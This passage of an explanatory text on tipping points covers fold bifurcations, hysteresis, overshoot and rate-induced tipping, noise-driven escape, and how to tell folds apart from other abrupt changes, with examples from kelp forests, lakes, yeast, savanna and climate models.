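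Bacteria can switch in this way too. At an intermediate concentration of TMG, cells stay on or off, whichever they already were. *Heritable Change Caused by Transient Transcription Errors* reports experiments in which single cells grew into colonies of about a hundred at such a concentration, to see whether descendants kept the founding cell's state. This paper and *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network* attribute some switches to mistakes in copying a gene into RNA. The faulty RNA soon disappears, but the cell's descendants inherit the new state. Their DNA and the TMG concentration are unchanged.

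Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell a temporary push from a lasting change in conditions. *Consequences of kelp forest ecosystem shifts and predictors of persistence* describes a kelp forest that turned into bare rock grazed by sea urchins after a marine heatwave and the loss of the sunflower sea star, which eats urchins. The forest has not recovered, even though the temperature has largely returned to normal. The authors interpret this as a shift to an alternative stable state. But if the sea stars are still missing, the conditions have not been fully restored, and a system with only one stable state could also fail to recover.

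### Whether the change can be undone

After a system has tipped, lowering the parameter restores the old state only if the parameter can fall below the return fold. In eastern Tasmania, for example, kelp collapses when there are more than about 2.2 urchins per square metre. It recovers only at 0.36 or fewer, according to *Climate-driven invasion and incipient warnings of kelp ecosystem collapse*. Undoing a collapse that happened right at the threshold would therefore require removing about five urchins in six, whereas removing a few beforehand would have prevented it. This is expensive but possible, so the collapse is reversible.

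The evidence for two separate thresholds varies in quality. *Phase-Shift Dynamics of Sea Urchin Overgrazing on Nutrified Reefs* reports an experiment with another urchin species in which urchins destroyed kelp at densities of 8 or more per square metre and kelp recovered at 4 or fewer. Its authors consider two thresholds more likely, but they concede that a single threshold between 4 and 8 would also fit the results.

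In other systems the return fold lies outside the reachable range. *E. coli* researchers can remove all the TMG, and a reef can lose all its urchins, but neither quantity can fall below zero. The model in *Immanent conditions determine imminent collapses* comes close to this limit, since its seaweed recovers only after nearly all the urchins are gone.

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, classify lakes by this criterion. Some recover in proportion to the cut in phosphorus input, some need an extreme cut for a period of time, and some do not recover through such cuts at all. A simple equation shows how similar lakes can end up in different classes:

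dp/dt = l − bp + p²/(1 + p²)

In this illustration, p is the phosphorus in the water, l is the inflow and b is the rate at which phosphorus leaves the water. The last term is the amount of phosphorus the sediment releases, and it rises steeply at intermediate p and then levels off. With b = 0.6, the clean state disappears when the inflow exceeds 0.102, and the lake recovers when the inflow falls below 0.090. With b = 0.45, the thresholds are 0.054 and −0.053. Inflow can't be negative, so once this lake is polluted, it stays polluted even if no phosphorus flows in.

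Managers of the second lake could still rescue it by changing b. If they flushed the lake with clean water until b reached 0.6, cutting the phosphorus inflow could again bring it to the return fold. The managers of Lake Veluwe cut the phosphorus inflow and also pumped in water with little phosphorus every winter. Sometimes people could reverse the control parameter but are reluctant to do so. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, that parameter is the benefit of AI, which few people would want to reduce.

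Finally, some states exist and remain stable at every possible value of the parameter, so there is no return fold. Consider a population of animals that must meet to breed:

dn/dt = n²(1 − n) − mn

Here n is the population, m is the death rate, and births are proportional to n² when animals are rare. At m = 0.21, there is a stable population of 0.7 and a critical mass of 0.3. If m exceeds 0.25, both disappear and the population dies out. If m then falls to 0.09, a population of 0.9 would be stable, but the actual population stays at zero, as it would at any positive death rate, because there are no animals left to breed. Releasing enough animals to exceed the critical mass, which is only 0.1 at m = 0.09, would restore the population.

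A policy that changes only the control parameter can therefore reverse a tip only if it can move the parameter past a return fold. Otherwise, an intervention must push the state across the basin boundary or change the system in another way, as flushing does in the lake.

The position of the return fold matters for climate policy because governments may let warming exceed a target and try to lower it later. *A simple dynamical system for representing climate tipping points with hysteresis* (Huntingford, Ritchie and Clarke, 2026) offers a model with few parameters for studying this. The user specifies the warming at which part of the climate system tips, the lower warming at which it returns, and the state at both points, and formulas then give the coefficients of the cubic equation. If the two thresholds are w degrees apart, the feedback parameter must be a = 3(w/4)^(2/3), which is the fold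 formula solved for a. A fifth number sets how slowly the system responds.

In their example, which uses arbitrary values, the system tips at 2.3 degrees of warming and returns at 0.4, so it has two stable states at 1.5 degrees, the lower limit named in the Paris Agreement. At 1.5 degrees, the state variable is about 7.6 if the system has never tipped and about 11.8 if it has. If the system has already settled in the upper state, cooling the planet from above 2.3 degrees to 1.5 would leave the system there, and only cooling to below 0.4 would restore it.

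This approach describes hysteresis but provides no evidence that any part of the climate has it, because the user supplies both thresholds. The return threshold is especially uncertain because very few detailed climate simulations have reversed the warming. Huntingford and colleagues also warn that the cubic form imposes a symmetry on the two basins that real systems may lack, and that a single state variable cannot represent one tipping event setting off another. They note that some quantities, such as average rainfall in many places, may show little hysteresis when warming is reversed.

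## Delay, overshoot, noise and speed of change

A bifurcation diagram shows where a system settles if its parameter is constant and nothing disturbs its state. In real systems, the parameter keeps changing and sometimes reverses direction, and the state fluctuates. The normal form of the fold, dx/dt = r + x², is simple enough to show how much each of these effects matters.

The examples here use the fishery with a constant catch, where r is the catch minus ¼ and x is ½ minus the stock. In one time unit, a small, unfished stock grows by a factor of about 2.7.

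### The bottleneck

To find out how long the state lingers near x = 0 when r is just above zero, we can write the equation as dt = dx/(r + x²) and integrate. The time needed to reach x is then arctan(x/√r)/√r plus a constant. The arctangent runs from −π/2 to π/2, so the whole passage from far left to far right takes

π/√r

This is about 31 time units at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001. The system spends exactly half of that time on the short stretch between −√r and +√r, which mathematicians call the bottleneck.

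In the fishery, a catch of 0.26 exceeds the largest sustainable catch by 0.01. The stock takes about 16 time units to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, then about 6 more to fall to zero. With a catch of 0.2501, the stock stays between 0.51 and 0.49 for 157 time units, and no realistic fish survey could distinguish this from a stable population. The lack of a collapse long after a parameter passed a suspected threshold is therefore weak evidence that the threshold lies higher. The delay also leaves time to reduce the catch.

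### Delay under a rising parameter

Parameters seldom jump to a new value and stop there. Suppose instead that r rises steadily, r = εt, and passes the fold at t = 0:

dx/dt = εt + x²

If we measure x in units of ε^(1/3) and time in units of ε^(−1/3), then ε cancels and the equation becomes dX/dτ = τ + X². One solution therefore describes every steady ramp, fast or slow. The solution that starts on the stable branch is X = Ai′(−τ)/Ai(−τ), where Ai is the Airy function, a standard function that physicists use in optics. X grows without limit when the denominator first reaches zero, at τ ≈ 2.34. In the original units, the jump comes at

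r ≈ 2.34 ε^(2/3)

| Increase in r per time unit | Value of r at the jump | Time since r passed the fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.023 | 23 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00023 | 234 |

With a slower ramp, the system jumps closer to the true threshold but takes longer to jump. If the catch rises by 0.001 per time unit, the stock is still at 0.57 when the catch passes 0.25. The stock falls to 0.5 when the catch is 0.26, and it is gone about 11 time units later.

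Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) note in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, citing earlier work, that the power of two-thirds holds for folds in general. The coefficient depends on the system. The delay also widens measured hysteresis loops. In the equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, the folds are at r = ±0.385, but if r were swept up and down at 0.001 per time unit, the jumps would appear at about ±0.40.

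### Overshoot

Because the jump is delayed, a parameter can pass the fold and come back before the old state is lost. To see how much time there is, let r follow a parabola:

r(t) = R − ct²

R is the peak overshoot. The parameter is past the fold while |t| is less than √(R/c), so the overshoot lasts T = 2√(R/c). Now try the straight line x = √c·t as a solution. Its slope is √c, and the right-hand side of the equation is R − ct² + ct² = R, so the line is a solution exactly when R = √c. Long before the peak this solution follows the stable equilibrium, and long after the peak it follows the unstable one. It therefore separates the states that return from those that escape. For a given c, the system returns if R is less than √c. Replacing c with 4R/T² turns this condition into

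R × T² < 4

An overshoot that peaks 0.04 past the fold can last up to 10 time units, and one that peaks 0.01 past it can last up to 20, so an overshoot four times as high has to be half as long. In the fishery, the catch could rise to 0.29 if it stayed above 0.25 for less than about 10 time units.

Ritchie and colleagues derived this law for folds in systems with any number of variables. Their version is

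d × R × T² ≤ 16

where d is the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance to the fold, measured just before the fold. In the normal form d is 4, which gives the limit above. In the lake illustration it is 12, so a nutrient peak of 0.04 beyond the fold may last only 5.8 time units. A system that recovers slowly has a small d and can stay past its fold for longer.

They tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. Wind from the ocean brings moisture, the moisture falls as rain and releases heat, and the warmer land draws in more wind. Haze from burning fuel and vegetation can weaken this feedback by reflecting sunlight. The control parameter is the share of sunlight reflected over the subcontinent, currently about 0.47, and the monsoon shuts down in a fold at about 0.53. If this share peaks 0.005 above the fold, the model monsoon survives about 30 years beyond it.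 If it peaks 0.02 above the fold, the monsoon survives about 15 years. They present these figures as an illustration, not as policy guidance, because the model is so simple.

The law holds only if the state starts close to its stable branch and disturbances in all other directions die out. The parameter must also change slowly compared with the system's own dynamics, go only slightly past the fold, and have a smooth, roughly parabolic peak. Applying the law requires knowing where the fold is, because R is the distance from the fold. This may be the hardest condition to meet in practice.

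Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, examined what happens when the overshoot is neither small nor slow. Their simplest case is a parameter that jumps from −R₀ to R, stays there for a time T and jumps back. The integral used for the bottleneck then gives the exact limit:

T = (2/√R) × arctan √(R₀/R)

If R is much smaller than R₀, the limit is close to π/√R, the full time needed to pass the bottleneck. This is longer than the parabola's 2/√R because the state starts far from the danger zone. If R is much larger than R₀, the limit is about 2√R₀/R, because the bottleneck hardly slows the state, which crosses the gap of 2√R₀ at a speed of about R. With R₀ = 0.01 and R = 1, the limit is about 0.2 time units, whereas the inverse-square law would allow 2.

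For smooth overshoots, the limit depends on the shape of the peak, but for most shapes it also falls below the inverse-square law once R exceeds R₀. Enache and colleagues conclude that high, fast overshoots are more dangerous than people had thought, and they apply this to the climate. By their own criterion, however, the inverse-square law should still be roughly right for the example by Huntingford and colleagues from the previous section. The fold there is at 2.3 degrees of warming, and a peak of 2.8 degrees exceeds it by 0.5, much less than the 2.3 degrees between the starting point and the fold.

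Huntingford and colleagues simulated this peak in their model, using a warming curve that continues the historical record as a parabola. They varied the system's inertia, which sets how slowly it responds. At inertias of 10 and 20 the system tipped. At 30 it moved a long way towards the new state and then came back, and at 1,000 it barely moved. Their formula gives a boundary of 27.8. Slow systems such as ice sheets would therefore be less likely to tip during such a peak than fast ones such as coral reefs, although the inertias in the example are arbitrary and don't represent any particular ice sheet.

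#### When one system pushes another past its fold

An overshoot can also come from a neighbouring system that tips. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, study a slow system that affects a fast one but is not affected by it. In one of their examples, the slow system x follows the same cubic equation as the lake illustration, slowed down by a factor ε, and the fast system y follows

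dy/dt = 2y² − 0.2 + γ·dx/dt

The constant γ is the strength of the coupling. The push on y is proportional to the speed of x, just as an ice sheet releases fresh water into the ocean only while it is shrinking. If the push exceeds 0.2, y is past its fold. While x tips, its speed rises to 4ε and then drops back to zero, so any overshoot is temporary.

With ε = 0.05, there is no overshoot if γ is below 1. By the authors' formula, the overshoot is safe if γ is between 1 and about 1.3, and y also tips if γ is higher. Halving ε doubles the coupling needed to produce an overshoot, so a slow enough collapse of the first system does not tip the second.

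That protection depends on the kind of coupling. If y responds to the state of x rather than to how fast x changes, the critical coupling approaches a fixed value as x gets slower. The formulas match the authors' simulations well when the two systems differ greatly in speed. The authors have also applied the formulas to simple models in which the Atlantic overturning circulation interacts with the Greenland ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest. The theory does not cover systems that influence each other in both directions.

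### Noise

Random disturbances can push a system out of its basin while its stable state still exists. To include them, we add a random term to the normal form:

dx = (r + x²)dt + σ dW

In a short time Δt, the last term adds a random step with a standard deviation of σ√Δt, so σ measures the strength of the noise. The landscape for this equation is V(x) = −rx − x³/3. When r is negative, the valley floor is at x = −√(−r), at a height of −⅔(−r)^(3/2), and the hilltop is at x = +√(−r), at a height of +⅔(−r)^(3/2). The barrier between them is therefore

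ΔV = (4/3)(−r)^(3/2)

It shrinks faster than the distance to the fold. Halving that distance lowers the barrier by about 65%.

The expected time to escape follows from a standard result for random motion in a landscape. The mean time to get from the valley to a point beyond the hill is exactly

(2/σ²) ∫ exp(2V(x)/σ²) [ ∫ exp(−2V(y)/σ²) dy ] dx

where the inner integral covers everything to the left of x. If the barrier is high compared with σ², the inner integral comes almost entirely from the valley floor and the outer one from the hilltop. Near these points V is approximately a parabola with curvature ±2√(−r), so each integral is a Gaussian and contributes a factor of √(πσ²/(2√(−r))). Multiplying everything together gives Kramers' formula, named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers:

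expected escape time ≈ (π/√(−r)) × exp(2ΔV/σ²)

| Parameter r | Barrier | Expected escape time with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.167 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| −0.09 | 0.036 | 14,000 |
| −0.04 | 0.011 | 130 |

Escape is practically impossible at r = −0.25 and routine at r = −0.04, although the stable state exists at both values. The last figure is rough because the barrier is barely higher than σ², and evaluating the integral numerically gives about 150. The formula is of no use closer to the fold.

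These are averages, and individual escapes come at random times. If conditions stay constant at r = −0.09, the chance of escaping in any 1,000 time units is about 7%, however long the system has already gone without escaping.

When r is also rising, noise makes the system tip earlier, while the delay makes it tip later. Suppose r rises by 0.0001 per time unit. Without noise, the system tips at r = 0.005, just past the fold. With σ = 0.1, adding up the escape rate as r rises gives a roughly even chance that the system has already tipped by r = −0.04.

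Noise weakens the overshoot law in the same way. Ritchie and colleagues compare the noise variance σ² with ε^(3/2), where ε now measures how fast the parameter passes through its peak near the fold. The inverse-square law still holds if the variance is much smaller than ε^(3/2), but the system almost certainly tips if it is much larger, because a slow passage gives the noise more time to act. For an overshoot of 0.01 that lasts 20 time units, ε is about 0.01 and ε^(3/2) is about 0.001, so a noise strength σ of around 0.03 is enough to matter. With noise, the system can also tip when the parameter comes close to the fold and turns back without crossing it.

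### Speed of change

A parameter that moves too fast can also make a system leave a stable state that never disappears. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin and colleagues show this with the equation

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here μ is a positive constant and λ is the condition that changes. For every fixed λ, the system has a stable equilibrium at −λ − √μ and an unstable one at −λ + √μ. Changing λ moves both by the same amount, so a bifurcation diagram against λ shows two parallel lines.

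Now let λ rise at a constant rate v. The state's position relative to the moving equilibria is y = x + λ, and it obeys

dy/dt = (v − μ) + y²

This is the normal form again, with v − μ in place of r. If v is less than μ, the state follows its equilibrium at a constant distance. If v is greater than μ, the state falls further behind until the moving basin boundary overtakes it.

With μ = 0.25, the stable equilibrium is at y = −0.5. At a rate of 0.24, the state settles at y = −0.1, well behind its equilibrium, but does not tip. At a rate of 0.26, it drifts through a bottleneck for about 31 time units and then grows without bound. Multiplying the recovery rate near the equilibrium by the distance to the basin boundary gives an estimate of 4μ, or 1, for the critical rate. The actual critical rate is μ, or 0.25, because recovery gets weaker as the state falls behind. If a disturbance has already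 displaced the state to y = 0.3, the critical rate falls to 0.16.

Whether the system tips depends on the total change in λ as well as the rate. In this example the equilibria are 1 apart, so even an instantaneous rise in λ of less than 1 leaves the state inside its basin. For larger changes, the exact overshoot formula applies, because a period in which v exceeds μ is an overshoot in the equation for y. If λ rises at 0.5, twice the critical rate, the system does not tip as long as the rise stops within 3.1 time units, when λ has risen by 1.57.

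Ashwin and colleagues changed two coefficients in their energy-balance model of the climate that describe how much sunlight ice reflects. They moved from one pair of values to another, and each pair has a stable climate. The temperature recovered when the rate constant for this change was 0.18 per year, but not when it was 0.19.

Rate-induced tipping doesn't require a second stable state. The same paper contains a model with one fast and one slow variable, whose only equilibrium attracts every starting state as long as λ is fixed. If λ changes too fast, the state breaks away from the equilibrium. Huntingford and colleagues note that researchers have attributed peatland fires to rate-induced tipping.

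### Three kinds of tipping and how to prevent them

Ashwin and colleagues use these differences to divide tipping into three kinds, and later reviews such as *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) use the same division. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the stable state disappears or becomes unstable. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances drive the system away from a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow.

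Preventing bifurcation-induced tipping requires keeping the parameter short of the fold or bringing it back within the time the overshoot law allows. If the parameter will end up beyond the fold anyway, approaching it more slowly only delays tipping.

Noise can still cause tipping when the parameter is kept short of the bifurcation, but a wider margin or smaller disturbances make it rarer. With σ = 0.1 and r = −0.04, the expected escape time is about 130. Moving r back to −0.09 raises it to 14,000, and halving σ instead raises it to about 80,000. Where the parameter is hard to change, shielding the system from shocks may therefore be more effective.

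Avoiding rate-induced tipping requires limiting how fast the condition changes, even if its final value would be harmless. Pausing between changes also helps. In the example with μ = 0.25, raising λ by 1.8 in a single step tips the system, but raising it in two steps of 0.9, with enough time to recover in between, does not.

Real tipping events can combine these mechanisms, so advice that suits one kind of tipping can make another worse. Ashwin and colleagues sketch a system whose stable state disappears only in a middle range of the parameter. Passing through this range slowly tips the system, but passing through it quickly doesn't give the state time to move far, so slowing down is the wrong response. They also sketch a system that tips if the parameter moves too slowly or too fast, but not at speeds in between.

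## How a fold is told apart from other sharp changes

Several mechanisms can make a system change suddenly, and a fold is only one of them. To argue that a particular system has a fold and will cross it, one has to establish five things:

1. The state settles. While the parameter is constant, the state comes to rest at a stable equilibrium. A quantity that only ever grows has no stable state to lose.
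2. The parameter changes more slowly than the state recovers, and the state has little influence on it.
3. Reinforcing feedback is strong enough to create an unstable equilibrium, and with it a critical mass.
4. The parameter's path leads to the value at which the stable equilibrium meets the unstable one and disappears.
5. Beyond the fold there is a distant state for the system to move to, or nothing stops it from running away. Otherwise the change may be too small to matter.

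A reinforcing feedback is not enough to establish a fold, though people often treat it as enough. In *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) warn that an experiment usually isolates one interaction, while the sum of all the feedbacks in the system may still be stabilising. For example, rare animals may struggle to find mates but have so much food that their population grows anyway. They are less strict about the choice of parameter, which can be a factor that the system itself affects if it changes very slowly compared with the state.

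### Changes that look like a fold

A record of a system crossing a fold shows a long quiet period, a steep change and a new plateau. At least three other mechanisms produce the same pattern. The equations below are illustrations.

In a steep reversible response, the system has one equilibrium, which moves a long way when the parameter changes a little. Take

dx/dt = r²⁰/(1 + r²⁰) − x

The equilibrium value of x is 0.11 at r = 0.9 and 0.87 at r = 1.1. If r rises slowly through this range, x climbs steeply and then levels off. A record of this rise alone can't show whether x would return along the same path if r fell.

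A transcritical threshold, du/dt = ru − u², has a stable state that rises gradually from zero as r increases past zero. The record can still look abrupt, because u may be very small when it starts to grow. Suppose u is one millionth when r passes zero, and r rises by 0.001 per time unit. After 140 time units u is still only 0.016, but 30 time units later it is 0.15. Someone looking at the record would see a jump at about r = 0.155 and put the threshold there, although it is at zero.

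Fast growth from a small start needs no change in conditions. Let x be the share of people who use a new product, and let it follow dx/dt = x(1 − x). Starting from one person in a million, the share takes 9.2 time units to reach 1%, but only 4.4 to go from 10% to 90%. The system did not cross a tipping point, because the initial state was never stable. But an observer who could not detect shares below 1% would see a long calm followed by an abrupt rise.

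Schröder and colleagues note that long cycles can also look like shifts between alternative states. Longer records suggest that abrupt shifts in the northern Pacific, which ecologists often cited as changes between such states, are part of a regular oscillation. Hidden differences in conditions could cause sharp boundaries between neighbouring sites or two-peaked distributions of sites, so neither pattern is conclusive evidence of alternative states. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) likewise treat field observations as hints of alternative stable states, not proof.

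### Tests that discriminate

Deciding between these mechanisms usually means intervening in the system, or finding a case where someone else already has. Four tests are useful:

| | Slow sweep of the parameter, up and down | Different starting states, same parameter | Pulse disturbance | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | Jumps at two different values | Two outcomes, separated by a critical mass | Permanent if it crosses the critical mass | Falls to zero as the square root of the distance to the fold |
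| Steep reversible response | Same path both ways | One outcome | Dies out | Stays above zero |
| Transcritical threshold | Same path both ways if the sweep is slow enough | One outcome for every start above zero | Dies out, unless it removes everything | Falls to zero in a straight line, then rises |
| Fast growth from a small start | Nothing to reverse, since no parameter changed | Same outcome, reached at different times | Shifts the timing | None at the starting state, where disturbances grow |

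The sweep has to be slow, because lag also produces a loop. In the transcritical example, when r rises by 0.001 per time unit, u takes off at about r = 0.155, but when r falls, u follows it down almost to zero, leaving a gap that looks like hysteresis. If r rises a hundred times more slowly, and a few newcomers keep u from dropping below one millionth, u takes off at about r = 0.014, and the gap closes as the sweep slows.

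Starting from different states avoids the sweep, but the experiment must run for a long time because two populations that are slowly converging can look like two stable outcomes. Schröder and colleagues therefore accept a state as stable only if it lasts at least one full lifespan of the longest-lived species involved, so that every original individual has been replaced. They also count it as evidence of alternative stable states when identical replicates end up in different states by chance, as expected of systems that start near a basin boundary.

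If a temporary pulse changes a system permanently, even though conditions return to what they were before, that is strong evidence of a second stable state. An effect that dies out is much weaker evidence against one, because a larger pulse might have pushed the system across the boundary between the two states.

The recovery rate helps distinguish a fold from a transcritical bifurcation. When the distance to the threshold shrinks to a quarter, the recovery rate falls to half at a fold and to a quarter at a transcritical bifurcation. Plotting the square of the rate against the parameter therefore gives a straight line for a fold, while for a transcritical bifurcation the rate itself gives a straight line. These relationships hold only close to the threshold, and with a few noisy measurements either line may fit.

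One might expect a transcritical threshold always to be gentle, but Banerjee, Baudena and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems*, describe one that isn't. In their model of the border between savanna and tropical forest, grass fuels fires that kill forest trees, and the trees shade out the grass. The forest's growth rate, μ, depends on rainfall and serves as the parameter:

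ds/dt = s(1 − s) − 1.8fs − 0.4s

df/dt = μf(1 − f) − 1.3sf − 0.02f

Here s is savanna vegetation and f is forest. With no forest, the savanna settles at s = 0.6. A few trees added to it grow at a rate of μ − 1.3 × 0.6 − 0.02, or μ − 0.8, so they die out when μ is below 0.8. Once μ exceeds 0.8, they spread and replace the savanna entirely. When μ is then lowered, the forest persists until μ falls to 0.03.

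This system has jumps, two stable states and a wide hysteresis loop, yet both thresholds are transcritical. Sweeps, different starts and pulses would all give the same results as at a fold, and only the recovery rate differs. After a few trees invade the savanna, they die out at a rate of 0.8 − μ, which falls linearly as μ rises. The system jumps because the mixed state of grass and trees is unstable, so the savanna has no intermediate state to move to when it loses its stability. The distinction hardly matters to a manager of the savanna, because the collapse is as abrupt and as hard to reverse as at a fold.

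### A fold mapped in yeast

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) carried out the starting-state test thoroughly enough to draw both branches of a fold. They grew budding yeast in a 2% sucrose solution. Yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have released. Growth per cell is therefore about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. At high densities, competition for food slows growth again.

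The control parameter was the daily dilution. At a dilution factor of 750, the researchers moved one part in 750 of each culture to fresh medium every day, so a population had to grow 750-fold in a day to maintain its size. They started cultures at a wide range of densities and followed them for several days. Cultures that began below a critical density died out, and denser ones converged on a stable population. Among replicates that began close to the critical density, some survived and others died out.

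Plotting the ratio of each day's density to the previous day's located the equilibria, which are the densities where this ratio is exactly 1. Repeating this at eight dilution factors gave a bifurcation diagram that included the unstable branch. At a factor of 250, the populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, they either survived or went extinct. As dilution increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met, and beyond that point every population collapsed.

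In a pulse test from the same study, populations settled for four days at dilution factors between 250 and 825, then spent one day in 30 grams of salt per litre. Those at the lower dilution factors recovered, while those at the higher ones died out, although they too had been stable before the shock. One would expect this if the critical density moves closer to the stable one as dilution increases.

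Unusually, the experiment meets all five conditions. The researchers controlled the parameter, so the yeast could not influence it. They measured the reinforcing feedback separately, and a simple growth model based on those measurements fitted the diagram. They did not sweep the dilution factor up and down, but they had little need to because they had mapped both branches. They also found that populations took longer to return to equilibrium near the fold. Slower recovery alone would also have been consistent with a transcritical threshold. Dai and colleagues suspect that an earlier, well-known experiment on water fleas in a deteriorating environment had crossed a threshold of that kind, without a catastrophic jump.

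### How common are alternative states?

Researchers chose yeast in sucrose because it was likely to have a fold. To find out how experiments turn out more generally, Schröder and colleagues collected 35 that had used a sweep, a pulse, different starting states or identical replicates. Fourteen were inconclusive, mostly because they ended too soon. Of the other 21, 13 found alternative stable states and 8 found that there were none.

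Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative states, but only three of the nine field experiments did. None of the positive results came from marine habitats. The comparison is rough, because the numbers are small and the organisms in the field experiments often lived longer and reproduced more slowly. Still, it suggests that finding alternative states in a laboratory is a poor guide to whether they occur in the field.

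For *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (2020), Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues gathered 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observations that others had made for other purposes, leaving out laboratory work. Each measurement compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one, for instance plant growth with and without added fertiliser. They sorted the measurements into 36 sets by type of pressure and response, and asked three questions about each set.

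The first test was whether the response changed with the strength of the pressure, and it did in 23 of the 36 sets. The second was whether the spread of responses changed, because results should become more varied once some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not. Eight sets showed a change, but in two the spread narrowed and in three it widened only under the most extreme pressure. That left three sets consistent with a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes in fertilised soil. The final test was for two separate clusters of responses, which would be expected if there were two stable states, and none of the 36 sets had them.

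Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that policies should not rely on finding thresholds. But they had also run their tests on artificial data, and these results weaken the evidence that thresholds are rare. With moderate noise, the test for clusters lost all its power to detect thresholds that they had built into the data. The test for spread declined quickly too, unless every ecosystem had its threshold at the same place. (Their methods section is more optimistic about the spread test than the main text is.)

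Lade and colleagues (2021) raised this problem in their reply. They argued that if thresholds lie at different pressures in different places, pooling the data hides them, so failing to find thresholds in pooled data does not invalidate the cases where researchers have found them. They did no new power analysis and relied on the original paper's simulations. The objection is a good one, because pooled data are a poor test of whether each ecosystem has its own threshold.

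In reply, Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) accept that thresholds exist and say their point was that thresholds are hard to detect. They add that a list of positive cases can't show how common thresholds are, because studies that look for thresholds and find none are hard to publish. Both sides have a point, and the proportion of ecosystems with alternative states is still unknown.

They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Lade and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew a threshold existed avoided it without knowing exactly where it was. Hillebrand and colleagues respond that ecosystem managers rarely know whether a threshold exists, and that official limits tend to become targets, as when governments set fishing quotas at the top of the recommended range.

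### How differences between units smooth a jump

Pooling units that have different thresholds hides their individual jumps. For example, suppose many separate units each follow dx/dt = r − c + x − x³, with c spread evenly between −0.2 and +0.2 across the units. Each unit jumps up when r reaches 0.385 + c, so the average rises gradually as r goes from 0.185 to 0.585.

Hysteresis remains after averaging. As r falls, the units drop back at values of r between −0.185 and −0.585, so at r = 0 the average is close to −1 when r is rising and close to +1 when it is falling. A smooth aggregate curve therefore doesn't prove that a change is reversible, and a sweep in both directions is still informative.

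If the units influence each other, the average can still jump. Suppose each unit that tips raises r slightly for all the others, by a total of g once every unit has tipped. The thresholds span a range of 0.4. If g is 0.2, the average rises over a range of 0.2, twice as steeply as before. If g exceeds 0.4, the first units to tip set off all the rest, and the average jumps. Differences in threshold therefore smooth the change only if they are large enough compared with the coupling.

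Neighbouring places in a landscape are coupled in this way, but only locally. *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world* (2021) shows that when conditions vary from place to place, crossing a tipping point may tip only part of the area. The boundary between the two states then matters more than the average state. In a dryland model that Banerjee and colleagues study, uniform vegetation disappears in a fold at a rainfall of about 5.8, in the model's units. If half of the land is already bare, bare soil spreads at a rainfall of 6.3, vegetation spreads at 6.4, and the boundary between them stands still at about 6.35. A large bare patch can therefore take over while rainfall is still well above the fold, but it does so gradually.

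Small differences in conditions can stop such a takeover. In the savanna model, forest normally takes over a patch of savanna when μ is 0.46. When Banerjee and colleagues varied μ by about 5% across the landscape, the boundaries stopped moving and patches of both forest and savanna persisted.

Patterns can also form where conditions are the same everywhere. Rietkerk, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2021), in *Evasion of tipping in complex systems through spatial pattern formation*, argue that this allows many ecosystems to avoid collapse. In drylands, plants help rain soak into the soil beneath them, which favours more plants nearby, but they draw water from further away. As rainfall declines, uniform vegetation develops gaps, then breaks up into stripes and later spots. The remaining plants collect water from the bare ground between them, so they can survive with less rain than uniform vegetation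 needs.

Whether patterns form before the fold depends on how fast water spreads. One of their examples, without space, is

db/dt = wb² − Mb

dw/dt = A − w − wb²

where b is plant biomass, w is soil water, A is rainfall and M is plant mortality. The fold is at A = 2M, where b = 1 and w = M. At that point, the slope of the first equation in b is M, which measures how strongly plants reinforce themselves, and the slope of the second in w is −2. The uniform state is stable up to the fold if M − 2 is negative. If water spreads e times as fast as plants, patterns form first when eM − 2 is positive. With the authors' values of M = 0.45 and e = 500, eM is 225, so the condition holds easily. It would fail only if e were below about 4.4.

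Satellite images support part of this account. In African drylands, vegetation patterns with different spacings exist side by side under similar conditions, and their spacing has stayed the same for decades while conditions changed. This fits the prediction that many patterns can be stable under the same conditions. The images don't show that any of these landscapes has passed the point where uniform vegetation would have collapsed, since nobody can observe that point in a landscape that is already patterned.

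Rietkerk and colleagues acknowledge that some spatial systems still tip, and *Vegetation Patterning Can Both Impede and Trigger Critical Transitions* (2025) finds that patterns can even trigger a transition. Bastiaansen (2023) notes in lecture slides that well-mixed or spatially confined systems behave as predicted by equations that leave out space. A yeast culture is small and well mixed compared with a savanna, which may be one reason researchers find alternative stable states more often in laboratory experiments than in field experiments.

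## Early warning signals

As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Random disturbances hit real systems all the time, so slower recovery should appear in ordinary measurements as fluctuations that get larger and last longer. Researchers call these changes early warning signals. They might reveal an approaching tipping point to someone who doesn't know the system's equations or where its fold is.

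### Why fluctuations grow near a fold

Let u be the distance from a stable equilibrium with recovery rate k. With noise of strength σ, small displacements follow

du = −k·u dt + σ dW

Over an interval Δt, recovery shrinks the existing displacement to e^(−kΔt)·u, and new shocks add a random amount that has nothing to do with u. The correlation between one measurement and the next, called the autocorrelation, is therefore

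e^(−kΔt)

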